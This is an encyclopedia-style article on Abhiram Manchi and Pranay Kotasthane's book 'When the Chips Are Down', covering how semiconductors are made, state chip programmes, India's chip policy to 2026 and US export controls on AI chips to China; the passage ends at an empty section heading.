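# Abhiram Manchi and "When the Chips Are Down": semiconductor geopolitics and AI computing power

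## The book, its authors and how chips are made

Abhiram Manchi is an Indian semiconductor engineer who wrote *When the Chips Are Down: A Deep Dive into a Global Crisis* with Pranay Kotasthane. Bloomsbury India published the book in November 2023. Kotasthane, a former Texas Instruments chip designer, is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a public policy school and think tank in Bengaluru. The book is a short history and analysis of the industry that makes chips for phones, cars, weapons and data centres, and of governments' contest over who may buy, design and make them. Manchi and Kotasthane argue that chipmaking requires countries to depend on one another, that state-run attempts at self-sufficiency have failed, and that denying chips to a rival is costly and hard to sustain.

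Manchi came to the subject through a narrow job in the chip industry. The writer Amit Varma interviewed both authors at length in late 2023 for The Seen and the Unseen's podcast episode *The Semiconductor Wars*. Manchi recalled that he studied electronics in Tamil Nadu, failed to get an electronics job on campus and spent a few months at a data analytics firm. Friends then referred him to Cypress Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley company with an office in Bengaluru. He kept the same role after the German chipmaker Infineon bought Cypress in 2020, and spent about five years in it in all. He supported the outside software that his colleagues used to design chips, and told Varma that he understood his own work but not how it fitted into the larger picture. A staff-style profile, Takshashila Institution's *Abhiram Manchi*, lists his title as Senior CAD (computer-aided design) Engineer.

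Manchi got some of that picture from a technology policy course at Takshashila. Kotasthane taught the part on semiconductors and geopolitics, and on his last slide he asked whether anyone wanted to help turn the material into a book. Manchi volunteered. They talked online every Monday at 9 p.m. for two and a half years, and by the time of the podcast they had met in person once. By then Manchi had left Infineon to study for an MBA and a master's degree in digital technology at Boston University.

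Kotasthane said that Manchi wrote much of the history, including how the American industry grew and how South Korea entered it, and that he himself wrote the frameworks and the comparisons between countries that succeeded and countries that did not. Manchi had written little for the public before. He said that thinking geopolitically did not come naturally to him and that he learned it from the weekly calls. The historical chapters and his interviews are therefore the main sources for his own views.

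There is little else to go by. Scroll.in's *Stories written by Abhiram Manchi* lists two pieces, both written with Kotasthane, one of them an extract from the book. The two also wrote an article for the Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) at the University of Pennsylvania, and Takshashila Institution's *When the chips are down* lists two podcasts on which they appeared together. All of this work is about chips and the politics around them, not AI safety as such.

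### The relay race

A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, that conducts electricity better than glass and worse than copper, which lets engineers control the current. They use it to build transistors, tiny switches in which a signal in one part of a circuit controls the current in another. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that contains many transistors and the connections between them. Kotasthane explained to Varma that before the integrated circuit, engineers had to wire transistors together one by one, and circuits above a certain size had too many wiring faults to be useful.

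Manchi compares chipmaking to a relay race in which one country finishes its part and hands the work to the next. Kotasthane had used the same comparison two years earlier, in Scroll.in's *Pranay Kotasthane makes the case for the Quad to take on China*, and credited it to Willy Shih of Harvard, whose version includes "hidden hurdles". A government can hinder another country's chipmaking at chokepoints, which are steps that one or a few firms or countries control.

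Making an iPhone's processor begins with design. A team at Apple decides what the chip has to do, such as take calls, play sound and load web pages, and describes this in a specialised language such as Verilog. Manchi compares the job to planning a city, with a district for each function and roads between them. Apple does not have to design every part from scratch, since the British firm Arm licenses ready-made blueprints that, by Kotasthane's account, are in every smartphone. Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so designers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the description into a layout. This software is the first chokepoint in chipmaking. Manchi names Cadence and Synopsys, both American, as the firms whose tools every leading-edge design needs; Kotasthane counts three American firms. (Leading-edge chips are made with the newest and finest manufacturing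 processes. Older, trailing-edge processes are still used for car, power and radio chips.) Designers are more widely spread than the firms that make their tools. About a fifth of them work in India, mostly for foreign companies, Kotasthane (2025) wrote in *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* (*aatmanirbhar* is Hindi for self-reliant).

Apple then sends the blueprint for the iPhone's processor to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Apple is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and has another company make them. Nvidia, which designs the processors behind most AI, does the same. TSMC's factories, or fabs, build the circuits in layers on discs of silicon called wafers.

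The hardest machine to replace in a leading-edge fab is the lithography scanner, which uses light to print the pattern of each layer on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes scanners that use it. Manchi said each machine costs 180 to 200 million dollars. *The price of independence*, from the IET's engineering magazine, gives a similar estimate of around 200 million dollars for a machine that images one layer of one wafer about every thirty seconds. Kotasthane adds that it takes two aircraft to deliver one. According to Manchi, ASML needed fifteen to twenty years of funding from governments and from chipmakers, including Intel, and it relies on about 150 products from other companies around the world. The tightest chokepoint in the chain is therefore itself a product of interdependence, which is strong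 evidence for the book's thesis.

TSMC's hold is different because a chipmaker can buy a scanner, if export licences permit, but cannot directly buy yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kotasthane attributes TSMC's lead to a recipe its engineers have refined over thirty or forty years, and sees it as a problem of knowledge more than machines. In 2021 he put Taiwan's share of the world's foundry revenue at nearly 73 per cent, and in 2025 he put its share of the world's advanced chips at over 60 per cent. These figures measure different things, so they do not show a decline.

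A chip leaves the fab as a bare square of silicon the size of a fingernail. It then goes through assembly and test, which many firms leave to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies. These companies check the chip for defects, add its external connections and seal it in the black casing visible inside a phone. Most of this happens in East and South-East Asia. The extract published on Scroll.in as *A new book examines how India can set up new and world-class* attributes this to the plants being expensive, though far less so than fabs, and needing large numbers of relatively low-skilled workers. Many more firms compete in assembly than in fabrication, so it is a chokepoint only in the loose sense that it is concentrated in a region, but not in a company. The authors expect some consolidation as packaging becomes more technical. The finished processor goes into a phone in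 China or India.

No country carries out every stage of chip production. In their CASI article, Manchi and Kotasthane cite an estimate by the American semiconductor industry association that six regions (the United States, South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Europe) each contribute at least 8 per cent of the industry's value. According to the book, the iPhone as a whole has more than 200 suppliers in 43 countries.

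### Why the industry split up

The early chip companies designed, made and packaged their own products, and Intel still designs and makes its own. Kotasthane explains why the industry later split these steps among different companies by contrasting two rules of thumb.

The better known is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore originally put the rate at a doubling every year and revised it to every two years in 1975, according to EmbeddedRelated, though Kotasthane dated the two-year figure to 1965 on the podcast. In 1965 a whole chip held 64 transistors, while Apple's A14, an iPhone processor from 2020, has 134 million per square millimetre.

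The other rule, which Moore attributed to Intel board member Arthur Rock, is that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). At that rate, about 19 per cent a year, the cost would rise from 1 billion dollars to 32 billion in twenty years.

Over the same twenty years in which Rock's law makes a fab 32 times as expensive, Moore's law gives ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many transistors on each chip. If the fab makes the same number of chips as before, its building cost per transistor falls to one thirty-second (32 divided by 1,024), so building new fabs was still worthwhile. But the industry promised its customers a larger drop. In the ideal case described in Chip History's *Moore's Law 101*, a chip costs about the same to make in every generation, so the cost of a transistor halves each time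 the number doubles. To keep the building cost per chip constant, a fab that costs 32 times as much must sell about 32 times as many chips. Rock's law therefore makes high sales volume as necessary as capital, and very few companies sell enough chips of their own design to reach that volume.

Taiwanese firms found a way round this in the 1980s by offering to make chips for any company. Suppose the 32-billion-dollar fab has to earn back its cost in four years, which is roughly how long Kotasthane gives a leading-edge process before a newer one overtakes it. A single design firm would have to pay 8 billion dollars a year, in good years and bad, whereas twenty equal customers of a foundry would each pay 400 million. This simplified example leaves out wages, materials, research and interest, but the proportions show why companies such as Nvidia could grow without owning a fab, and why a new fab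 with one government as its only customer has poor prospects.

Actual costs have not followed Rock's law exactly. An advanced fab now costs more than 10 billion dollars, and TSMC's capital spending is typically 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue, according to Conversable Economist. High costs explain why there are few fabs, but not why they are where they are. Kotasthane gives other reasons for their location. Wages were lower in East Asia, and chipmaking was a dirty business that Americans did not want nearby but Taiwanese companies accepted in order to enter the industry. Government policy also contributed. The American share of world production fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2021, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

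### Why the authors call chips meta-critical

Governments paid little attention to chipmaking while it worked. Kotasthane calls chips "meta-critical", a term he was using by 2021, meaning that other critical technologies depend on them. He gives three reasons for their sudden importance.

Chips are a geopolitical issue because the United States and China both regard technology as a source of national power. China relies heavily on foreign suppliers for chips, so the United States has chosen to apply pressure there. Taiwan, which China claims, is in the middle of the supply chain. In 2021, Kotasthane also mentioned the fear of spying devices hidden in hardware.

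The economic reason is that concentration is risky even if no government means any harm. A drought in Taiwan, an earthquake in Japan or a late delivery from ASML would hold up even factories that do not deal directly with the affected supplier. During the pandemic, for example, demand for cars fell and chipmakers gave the spare capacity to laptops and data centres. When car sales recovered, carmakers could not get the chips they needed.

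The technological reason is the simplest: better AI needs better chips, and so do self-driving cars and the next generation of mobile networks.

Strictly, only the last of these fits the word, and it would fit electricity too. Chips differ from electricity in the concentration described above, since most countries can generate their own power but none can make its own leading-edge processor from start to finish. The evidence for the three is also uneven, because the car shortage happened but a seizure of Taiwan is a forecast. Kotasthane himself thinks the island's importance to the industry is overstated in current politics. He expects a real shock if China invaded, but he does not expect everyone else to end up depending on a Chinese-run TSMC. The plants need Dutch equipment and Japanese materials, which would stop arriving, and engineers, who could work elsewhere.

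The three reasons also call for different remedies. A second plant anywhere outside the danger zone is enough to guard against earthquakes. Guarding against a hostile government requires a plant in a friendly country, though not necessarily at home, and most of the authors' advice depends on the distinction between the two.

### Reception

Reviewers liked the book's brevity and its point of view. Kumar (2024), in *Semiconductor Geopolitics*, called it concise and the first book to treat the subject comprehensively from an Indian perspective, but thought it overrated open-source hardware and missed the chance to set out a detailed agenda for India. Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Geo-economics on the frontline*, read it in one sitting and thought it told the Asian history well but left the future "somewhat undecided". The reviewer in Takshashila Institution's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?*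 found the chapters "disjointed at times" but recommended the book as a template for writing about the geopolitics of other technologies. That review appeared on the blog of Kotasthane's own employer, and Shree Kumar had hosted the discussion announced in Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila hosted a #BookLounge Discussion on When The Chips Are Down*, so neither review is fully independent.

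## Whether governments can build a chip industry at home

Manchi and Kotasthane think governments can usefully pay for research, buy early products and open markets, but that state-run chip companies in closed economies fall behind. Kotasthane told Varma on The Seen and the Unseen that the main lesson he drew from the history was that governments should never run semiconductor companies. Manchi's chapters cover the American part of that history, which begins with a private monopoly.

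### Bell Labs and its patents

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran nearly all of America's long-distance telephone network. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for a better way to amplify calls, which faded badly between New York and Chicago. Manchi thinks AT&T's monopoly helped the research at first. AT&T had no competitors, so it could pay for projects that took ten years or came to nothing, and junior staff could approach any senior researcher and join in.

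In Manchi's account, AT&T later grew complacent, and the government spread the company's knowledge to others. The armed forces, at first the industry's only customer, kept the right to distribute whatever a contractor learned under a military contract, so Bell Labs wrote quarterly reports that competitors such as Texas Instruments could read. The government also filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1949 and settled it in 1956. AT&T kept its factories because the Department of Defense lobbied hard against a break-up, but it had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

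Manchi said that the settlement freed around 7,000 patents and raised follow-on innovation by 17 to 20 per cent. His figures are close to those in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), which reports 7,820 patents and a rise of 17 per cent over five years. Manchi described the rise as a comparison with Bell Labs' own work, but the economists measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, using matched patents that Bell did not own as the control group (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, the journal version). Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies.

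Manchi left out the most useful finding, that innovation rose only outside telecommunications. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival telephone maker gained little from free patents. A chip start-up could use the same patents and sell to anyone. This fits Manchi's position, since it suggests that free knowledge helps newcomers only where they can reach customers.

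Kotasthane explains the government's generosity with "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor, who studies the politics of innovation. When a country's external military and economic threats outweigh its internal divisions, it is more willing to spend on research, even though research has no immediate benefit for voters. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Manchi said, the United States added more than 100 million dollars to its spending on education and research, and it soon had a space agency that put chips in its Apollo spacecraft. The idea explains why a government spends but not why the spending works, since the Soviet Union also faced threats and spent heavily on chips without the same success.

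### The dispute with Japan

American policy worked less well in the 1980s, when the government tried to protect its chip companies from competition from Japan, an ally. The United States had helped build Japan's electronics industry after the war, as Manchi notes. Chris Miller's *Chip War* makes the same point, according to the Reserve Bank of India's review of the book. Japanese companies concentrated on memory chips, which store data and were then easier to design and make than logic chips, which do the calculating. They had better yields than the Americans and charged less. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments complained to the Reagan administration that Japan was dumping chips on the American market at prices they could not match.

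The administration responded with price floors, tariffs that Shree Kumar puts at 100 per cent, and a target of 20 per cent of Japan's chip market for all foreign chips, not only American ones. Manchi calls the target a mandate. It came from a side letter to a 1986 agreement between the American and Japanese governments.

Customers in both countries paid more. South Korean companies undercut the newly expensive Japanese chips and went on to dominate the memory market. Samsung had been making memory chips since 1983, so the dispute gave an opening to an existing South Korean industry. The American government also paid a consortium of chipmakers $100 million a year for five years. Manchi called the results mixed and thought the money mainly helped the members keep their prices low for longer.

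Intel moved to logic chips and did far better there than it had in memory. Kotasthane points out that the government had wanted to win back the memory market and had not planned Intel's move. This is a fair criticism of the policy's designers, although nobody can say whether Intel would have survived the change without the protection.

### Three state programmes that fell behind

The Soviet Union built a new city, Zelenograd, as its answer to Silicon Valley. Engineers there received smuggled American chips with orders to copy them. Moore's law makes copying a poor strategy, because a copy that takes four years to perfect has a quarter as many transistors as the latest original. The military was the only customer, and funding rose and fell with the government's priorities.

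China made semiconductors a national priority in a twelve-year plan in 1956, and its engineers produced their first chip in 1965, before Taiwan or South Korea, as Manchi and his co-author recount in their CASI article. The state factories then failed to keep up, and the Cultural Revolution stopped what progress there was. When the government tried again in the 1980s, most of the companies missed their production targets. The industry improved only after foreign investment arrived in the 1990s. Even then, the national champions did worse than Chinese firms with foreign funding, according to the political scientist Douglas Fuller, whose work the book cites.

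Two state-owned Indian companies, Bharat Electronics Limited and Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL), obtained technology from Western chipmakers. According to the reviewer for Takshashila Institution, SCL was not far behind the best in the world in the 1980s. SCL made chips for the space programme but had no products for consumers or industry, and government budgets could not cover the constant upgrading.

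Manchi and Kotasthane see the same three causes in all these failures:

- State companies had no pressure to keep upgrading. They started well, then fell so far behind that even government departments preferred to buy better and cheaper chips from abroad.
- They had no rivals at home. The Indian government thought it wasteful to pay two companies for the same work, so it gave chipmaking to SCL and confined BEL to assembly.
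- Trade was closed. Governments wanted to save foreign currency, so they taxed imports heavily, and equipment that the companies needed sat in ports waiting for official approval.

The causes are plausible, but these histories cannot show how much each one mattered. All three countries combined state ownership with closed trade, so either could have been the main cause. The Cold War also cut China and the Soviet Union off from American technology, and a fire in 1989 wrecked SCL's fab.

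### Why a space programme is a poor model

Indians have a particular reason to expect more from the state, because its space agency landed a rover near the Moon's south pole in 2023 with the Chandrayaan-3 mission. Manchi and Kotasthane wrote their CASI article to explain why the same approach would not produce chips.

A space agency needs to satisfy one buyer, the government, which wants a few rockets and satellites. Because of Rock's law, a fab needs several large customers to recover its costs. The supply chain for space is also short enough for a country to bring most of it home after some initial help from abroad, as India did with American and Soviet technology. The supply chain for chips is much longer, and no scientist, however brilliant, could do the same for it.

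The costs differ just as much. The three Chandrayaan missions together cost 1,977 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). "When the Chips Are Down" compares this with about 16,000 crore, eight times as much, for a single plant in Gujarat where the American company Micron would package memory chips. Packaging is one of the cheaper stages of chipmaking.

The 16,000 crore is probably the public subsidy for the plant, however, rather than its full cost. Outlook Business' *$10 Billion Bet*, an interview with both authors, puts the cost at 2.75 billion dollars, which was nearly 23,000 crore at the time. It says the central and state governments were paying 70 per cent of that, or 3.2 crore for each of 5,000 expected jobs. Both calculations come to 16,000 crore. If the figure is the subsidy, the authors' comparison is more striking than they realised, because India was giving one foreign company's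 packaging plant eight times what it had spent on its three Moon missions.

### The case for state support

Taiwan is evidence that governments can build a chip industry. A state laboratory, ERSO, acquired the technology, trained engineers and spun off companies. The government also supplied about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. In South Korea, the state steered cheap credit to conglomerates such as Samsung, which were big enough to bear years of losses on memory chips. Governments also helped pay for ASML's extreme ultraviolet scanners. Private investors will rarely risk billions on a newcomer competing with companies that have decades of experience, so without state money there might be no newcomers.

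Kotasthane told Varma that government intervention had played a role in the industry, especially in the parts that need the most capital, and that this was "tough for me to reconcile" with his general distrust of it. But he argued that such programmes fail nine times out of ten, so the famous successes give a false impression. He also said that people who credit South Korea's rise to its conglomerates forget that the country had earlier cut import tariffs, devalued its currency and opened itself to American manufacturers.

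The reply about South Korea is the better one. "Nine times out of ten" is a guess, and even an accurate failure rate would prove little. If no country can enter the industry without state help, a government that wants to enter has to compare the cost of several failures with the value of one success like TSMC. Kotasthane could show that state support does harm only with examples of countries that entered without it and did better, and there are hardly any.

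In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) concluded that government support had been vital to the industry's growth and that China's subsidies were not exceptional for a market of its size. Both findings count against a general suspicion of subsidies. But their preliminary estimates suggest that chipmakers learn less from their own production experience than people commonly believe, which weakens the usual argument for protecting a young industry until it matures. Much of what chipmakers learn also spreads abroad, partly through fabless companies that work with foundries in other countries. A government that pays for a fab therefore pays for some knowledge that other countries will gain too, which is a reason to share the cost with them, as Manchi and Kotasthane recommend.

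The largest recent American experiment is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside 52 billion dollars for factories and research. Kotasthane said in 2023 that America was short of skilled people, not money. TSMC nevertheless began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, using a process only a generation or so behind its best. The subsidy helped bring leading-edge production to the United States, but it did not make the country self-sufficient, because the factory belongs to a Taiwanese company and prints its chips with Dutch machines. Kumar reports that Kotasthane and Manchi expected the world's new subsidies to make the supply chain slightly more diversified, which is consistent with the results in Arizona so far.

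The evidence does not show that governments in general cannot build a chip industry. Taiwan's government was at least as involved as India's, but it let several companies compete, and they had to sell to foreign customers who could go elsewhere. SCL had no competitors and no such customers.

### What the book advises India to do

After its state chip companies declined, India announced policies in 2007 and 2013 to attract private chipmakers, but neither produced a commercial fab. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is India Ready for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) gives inadequate financial incentives as one reason. Kotasthane puts more weight on tax and trade. A new fab earns nothing for three to five years, so investors have to trust the government, and India had damaged that trust by trying to tax the telephone company Vodafone retrospectively. From about 2015 India also raised import duties,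 although a chip factory has to import a great deal before it can export anything.

The government tried again in December 2021 with a programme worth 10 billion dollars. It offered to pay half the cost of a plant upfront, whereas earlier schemes had promised to reimburse companies later.

The book's advice starts from India's large pool of chip designers. Kotasthane's first priority would be to train more of them and get Indian engineers into every stage of the industry, including running plants. In the extract on Scroll.in, the authors call this talent India's only potential geopolitical lever, though an indirect one, because a government cannot easily direct engineers in a crisis.

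Kotasthane and Manchi call chip assembly and testing (OSAT) a "much more exciting stage" for India than fabs. It suits a country with plenty of low-skilled labour and a growing phone-assembly industry. They would also have India start one trailing-edge fab, since demand for older chips is still large. Kotasthane said it would be good if a fab came and fine if it did not, because real expertise would take thirty or forty years.

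Building a chip industry at home depends on cheaper imports. The authors told Outlook Business that chips are Taiwan's largest import as well as its largest export, and that Taiwanese officials had repeatedly asked India to cut tariffs on the products chipmakers need. India's own design start-ups had equipment stuck at customs. The authors credited the Indian government with a simpler sales tax, lower corporate tax and new infrastructure, but thought its trade policy was getting worse.

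The last recommendation is to put new money into SCL so that the armed forces have a trusted source of chips. Shree Kumar found this inexplicable because it contradicts the book's findings, and he suggested a private domestic fab instead. He is right about the inconsistency, since the state would again be SCL's owner and main customer. The authors could defend the spending as a security expense that need not make a profit, like a naval dockyard, but then it should not count as part of a plan to build an industry.

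Kumar also thought the book's plan for the trailing-edge fab was too modest. The book proposes a 40-nanometre process, which was about fifteen years old at the time. (Chipmakers name each generation of processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.) Kumar preferred 28 nanometres, which is more efficient and has more uses.

### India's results to late 2026

Tata, India's largest industrial group, agreed with Kumar and chose 28 nanometres as the starting point for the country's first large commercial fab, at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that India's latest attempt was going well "and without major hiccups".

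In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the fab would mainly use a 90-nanometre process. Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, called the technology decades old. A Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story, 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), includes Tata's reply that it had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. But in the group's annual report for the year to March 2025, the chairman wrote that Tata had chosen to start at 28, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. Powerchip said, correctly, that starting with mature processes is normal. This suggests that the book's caution was more realistic than Kumar's ambition, and even 40 nanometres would have been too hopeful for a first step.

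Tata had planned to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects it in mid-2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The fab will cost $10.7 billion, and the state is to pay half.

Packaging has gone much better, as the authors hoped. By November 2026 the government had approved twelve projects and five were in commercial production, an official said in IANS's *India's chip industry push moves from policy to execution under Semicon 2.0* (2026). All five package and test chips rather than make them. Micron's plant opened in February, and one owned by the Indian company Kaynes opened in March. CG Semi, a venture of an Indian engineering company with Japanese and Thai partners, followed in July. Rakesh Kumar's *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL,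 Suchi Semicon units* (2026) reported that those two smaller Indian companies started production on the same day in September.

India's CG Semi is investing 7,600 crore rupees over five years and will package 200 million chips a year at first, rising to 500 million, according to *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026). The company began commercial production 27 months after breaking ground, and its operators trained in Malaysia, according to *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (IANS, 2026).

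These plants show that a government can get packaging factories built quickly if it pays half the cost or more. In 2023 the authors had worried that tariffs and unpredictable policy would keep companies away, but the subsidies seem to have been large enough to attract at least some of them anyway. A few months of production cannot show whether the factories can compete, since SCL also started well.

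In July 2026, the government approved a further 1.28 trillion rupees (about 13.3 billion dollars) for new investments in chip design, manufacturing equipment and supply chains. This is closer to the authors' priorities than another fab would be, but it does not address the tariffs.

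## Export controls against interdependence

Subsidies like India's build up a country's own chip industry. A government can also try to hold back a rival's, as the United States has done since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. So far, as Manchi and Kotasthane expected, some restricted chips have still reached China and American policy has wavered, but China is still far behind in AI chips.

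### Siliconcraft

The authors coined the word "siliconcraft" for the use of semiconductors as an instrument of state power. On The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane stressed that the framework describes what governments may do without recommending it. He listed four aims: denying chips to a rival, outpacing the rival, making supply chains resilient, and influencing the rival's citizens. He gave instruments for the first three.

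| Aim | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Deny | Sanctions and export controls; limits on where chip engineers may work; bans on military use of chips that stay on open sale; screening of investment |
| Outpace | Industrial espionage; poaching engineers; partnerships; subsidies at home; economic coercion; freer movement of engineers among partners; keeping the rival dependent on one's own products and two steps behind |
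| Make supply chains resilient | Open-source hardware; maps of who supplies whom; partnerships that spread production |

Kotasthane thinks people underrate the side effects of denial. The United States can forbid TSMC from supplying a Chinese company because TSMC relies on American technology, but TSMC then loses the sale. He expected it to accept this for political reasons while business was good, and to look for a back-room deal if business turned bad. Limits on engineers slow research for everyone. Bans on military use are hard to enforce, because a chip sold for one purpose can end up being used for another. Denial also encourages the rival to build its own capacity in the area where it has lost access.

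The United States has tried both export controls and interdependence, but the two work against each other because a government cannot cut a rival off from its chips and also keep the rival dependent on them.

### Why American officials chose denial

According to Kotasthane's *Siliconpolitik* (2021), the first Trump administration restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, software and intellectual property because it sensed that semiconductors were a weak link in China's technology. The Biden administration went further. In September 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and America needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The October rules followed three weeks later. When the Commerce Department tightened them in 2023, it said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military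 advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

David Feith, who has worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, argues in *AI American Dream* that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale, so a country with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Delaying China might therefore be worth the drawbacks. On this view, the controls can succeed without being airtight or permanent, as long as China has much less computing power than the United States during the years when AI is advancing fastest.

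### Cooperation in small groups

Kotasthane would rather outpace China by working with a few countries, an approach he calls plurilateral cooperation. In 2021 he proposed that the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) form a chip partnership. The United States leads in design, Australia has minerals such as gallium, and India has engineers. Two Japanese companies make 57 per cent of the world's silicon wafers. The four countries would pool money for fabs, including trailing-edge ones, and could give one another's fabless companies preferential access.

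Manchi did not reject denial altogether. His first goal for the Quad was enough spare capacity that no adversary could dominate the supply chain. His second was enough expertise to outpace China and, if relations worsened, to restrict its access to technology.

The Quad's main weakness is that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not in it. Pax Silica, a newer American-led group announced in late 2025, does include South Korea. In *Pax Silica*, Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts list it among twelve members, along with India and Japan, but Taiwan and the Netherlands take part without having signed. A country that uses export controls also has to expect others to use them against it. China processes 85 to 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and in 2025 it used export controls on them to win tariff concessions from Washington.

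Manchi hopes for broader cooperation than any such club would provide. In his best case, countries return to their earlier level of cooperation, with trade agreements and no customs duties. In his worst case, China tries to do everything alone and the rest of the world has to do the same, so they share less knowledge and every chip costs more. Kotasthane adds that higher prices would reduce demand, then revenue, then research, until progress stalled.

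By this measure, Pax Silica is closer to Manchi's worst case than to his best, because it aims to build a supply chain without China. Friendly countries can therefore cooperate with each other while denying chips to China, and their cooperation doesn't settle whether they should.

Kotasthane also warned that countries outside the dispute would fear being targeted next and would start subsidising their own industries. His warning had some basis, because in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped AI chip sales to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

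### Has denial slowed China?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Epoch measures the processing power of these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips needed to match it. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the processing power on average, so its total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

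One cause is that SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet scanners and has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Epoch does not expect China to have advanced scanners of its own until after 2030.

Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is another constraint. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and this year's has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to raise yield, because the share without a defect falls exponentially as the area grows. For example, if a process left an average of one fatal defect in every 500 square millimetres, about 26 per cent of the larger pieces would work and 45 per cent of the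 smaller ones.

The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half will use a slower kind of memory. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips also contained processors made by TSMC, so their number overstated what China could produce alone.

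There is also evidence for Kotasthane's prediction that export controls would spur rapid growth in whatever America had just denied China. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from 7.5 billion dollars to 12 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. China's memory production is growing even faster. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

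Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia soon, because Nvidia's chips are improving as well. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

The book also predicted, in a passage Bhattacharjee quotes, that rivalry would produce "nonlinear breakthroughs". Huawei's best candidate for such a breakthrough is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors to make up for coarser printing. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's stacked chips.

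China's ambition to make its own chips predates the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that Beijing identified its dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago. Kotasthane's 2021 paper describes the early controls as an attempt to stop an existing Chinese plan for 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025. Some of the growth since 2022 would therefore have happened without the controls.

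Export controls have slowed China's AI chip production much more than they have spurred it. Epoch's figures are estimates, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, its output this year is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The effect in the 2030s is harder to judge, because by then China may have its own lithography scanners and plenty of memory.

### Open-source chip design

Manchi sees RISC-V, a free instruction set from the University of California, as a way for China to escape two of the chokepoints. An instruction set is the set of basic commands a chip understands, and most processors use one of two. Intel controls x86, which is common in laptops, and Arm controls the one used in phones. Anyone may use RISC-V, so Manchi thinks it suits China perfectly. According to Kumar, the foundation behind RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in late 2019 because members,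 including Huawei and Alibaba, feared American trade restrictions.

Open-source EDA tools could do the same for design software. The American defence research agency DARPA has supported one such project, OpenROAD, since 2018. China has reason to want an alternative because the American government restricted sales of EDA software to China in May 2025, though it lifted the restrictions in July.

Manchi said the open tools could handle only very basic chips, that public information on chip design was at least ten years old, and that both technologies needed much more work before they became as common as Linux, the free operating system. Kumar thinks the book overrates open hardware but compares it to open-source software twenty years earlier, and notes that chip designers guard their best work much more closely than programmers do.

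They agree that the technology is immature but differ over how much it matters. Huawei's difficulties support Kumar's view. The company can already design AI chips, but it lacks fine-scale circuit printing and fast memory, and a free instruction set provides neither.

### Enforcing the controls

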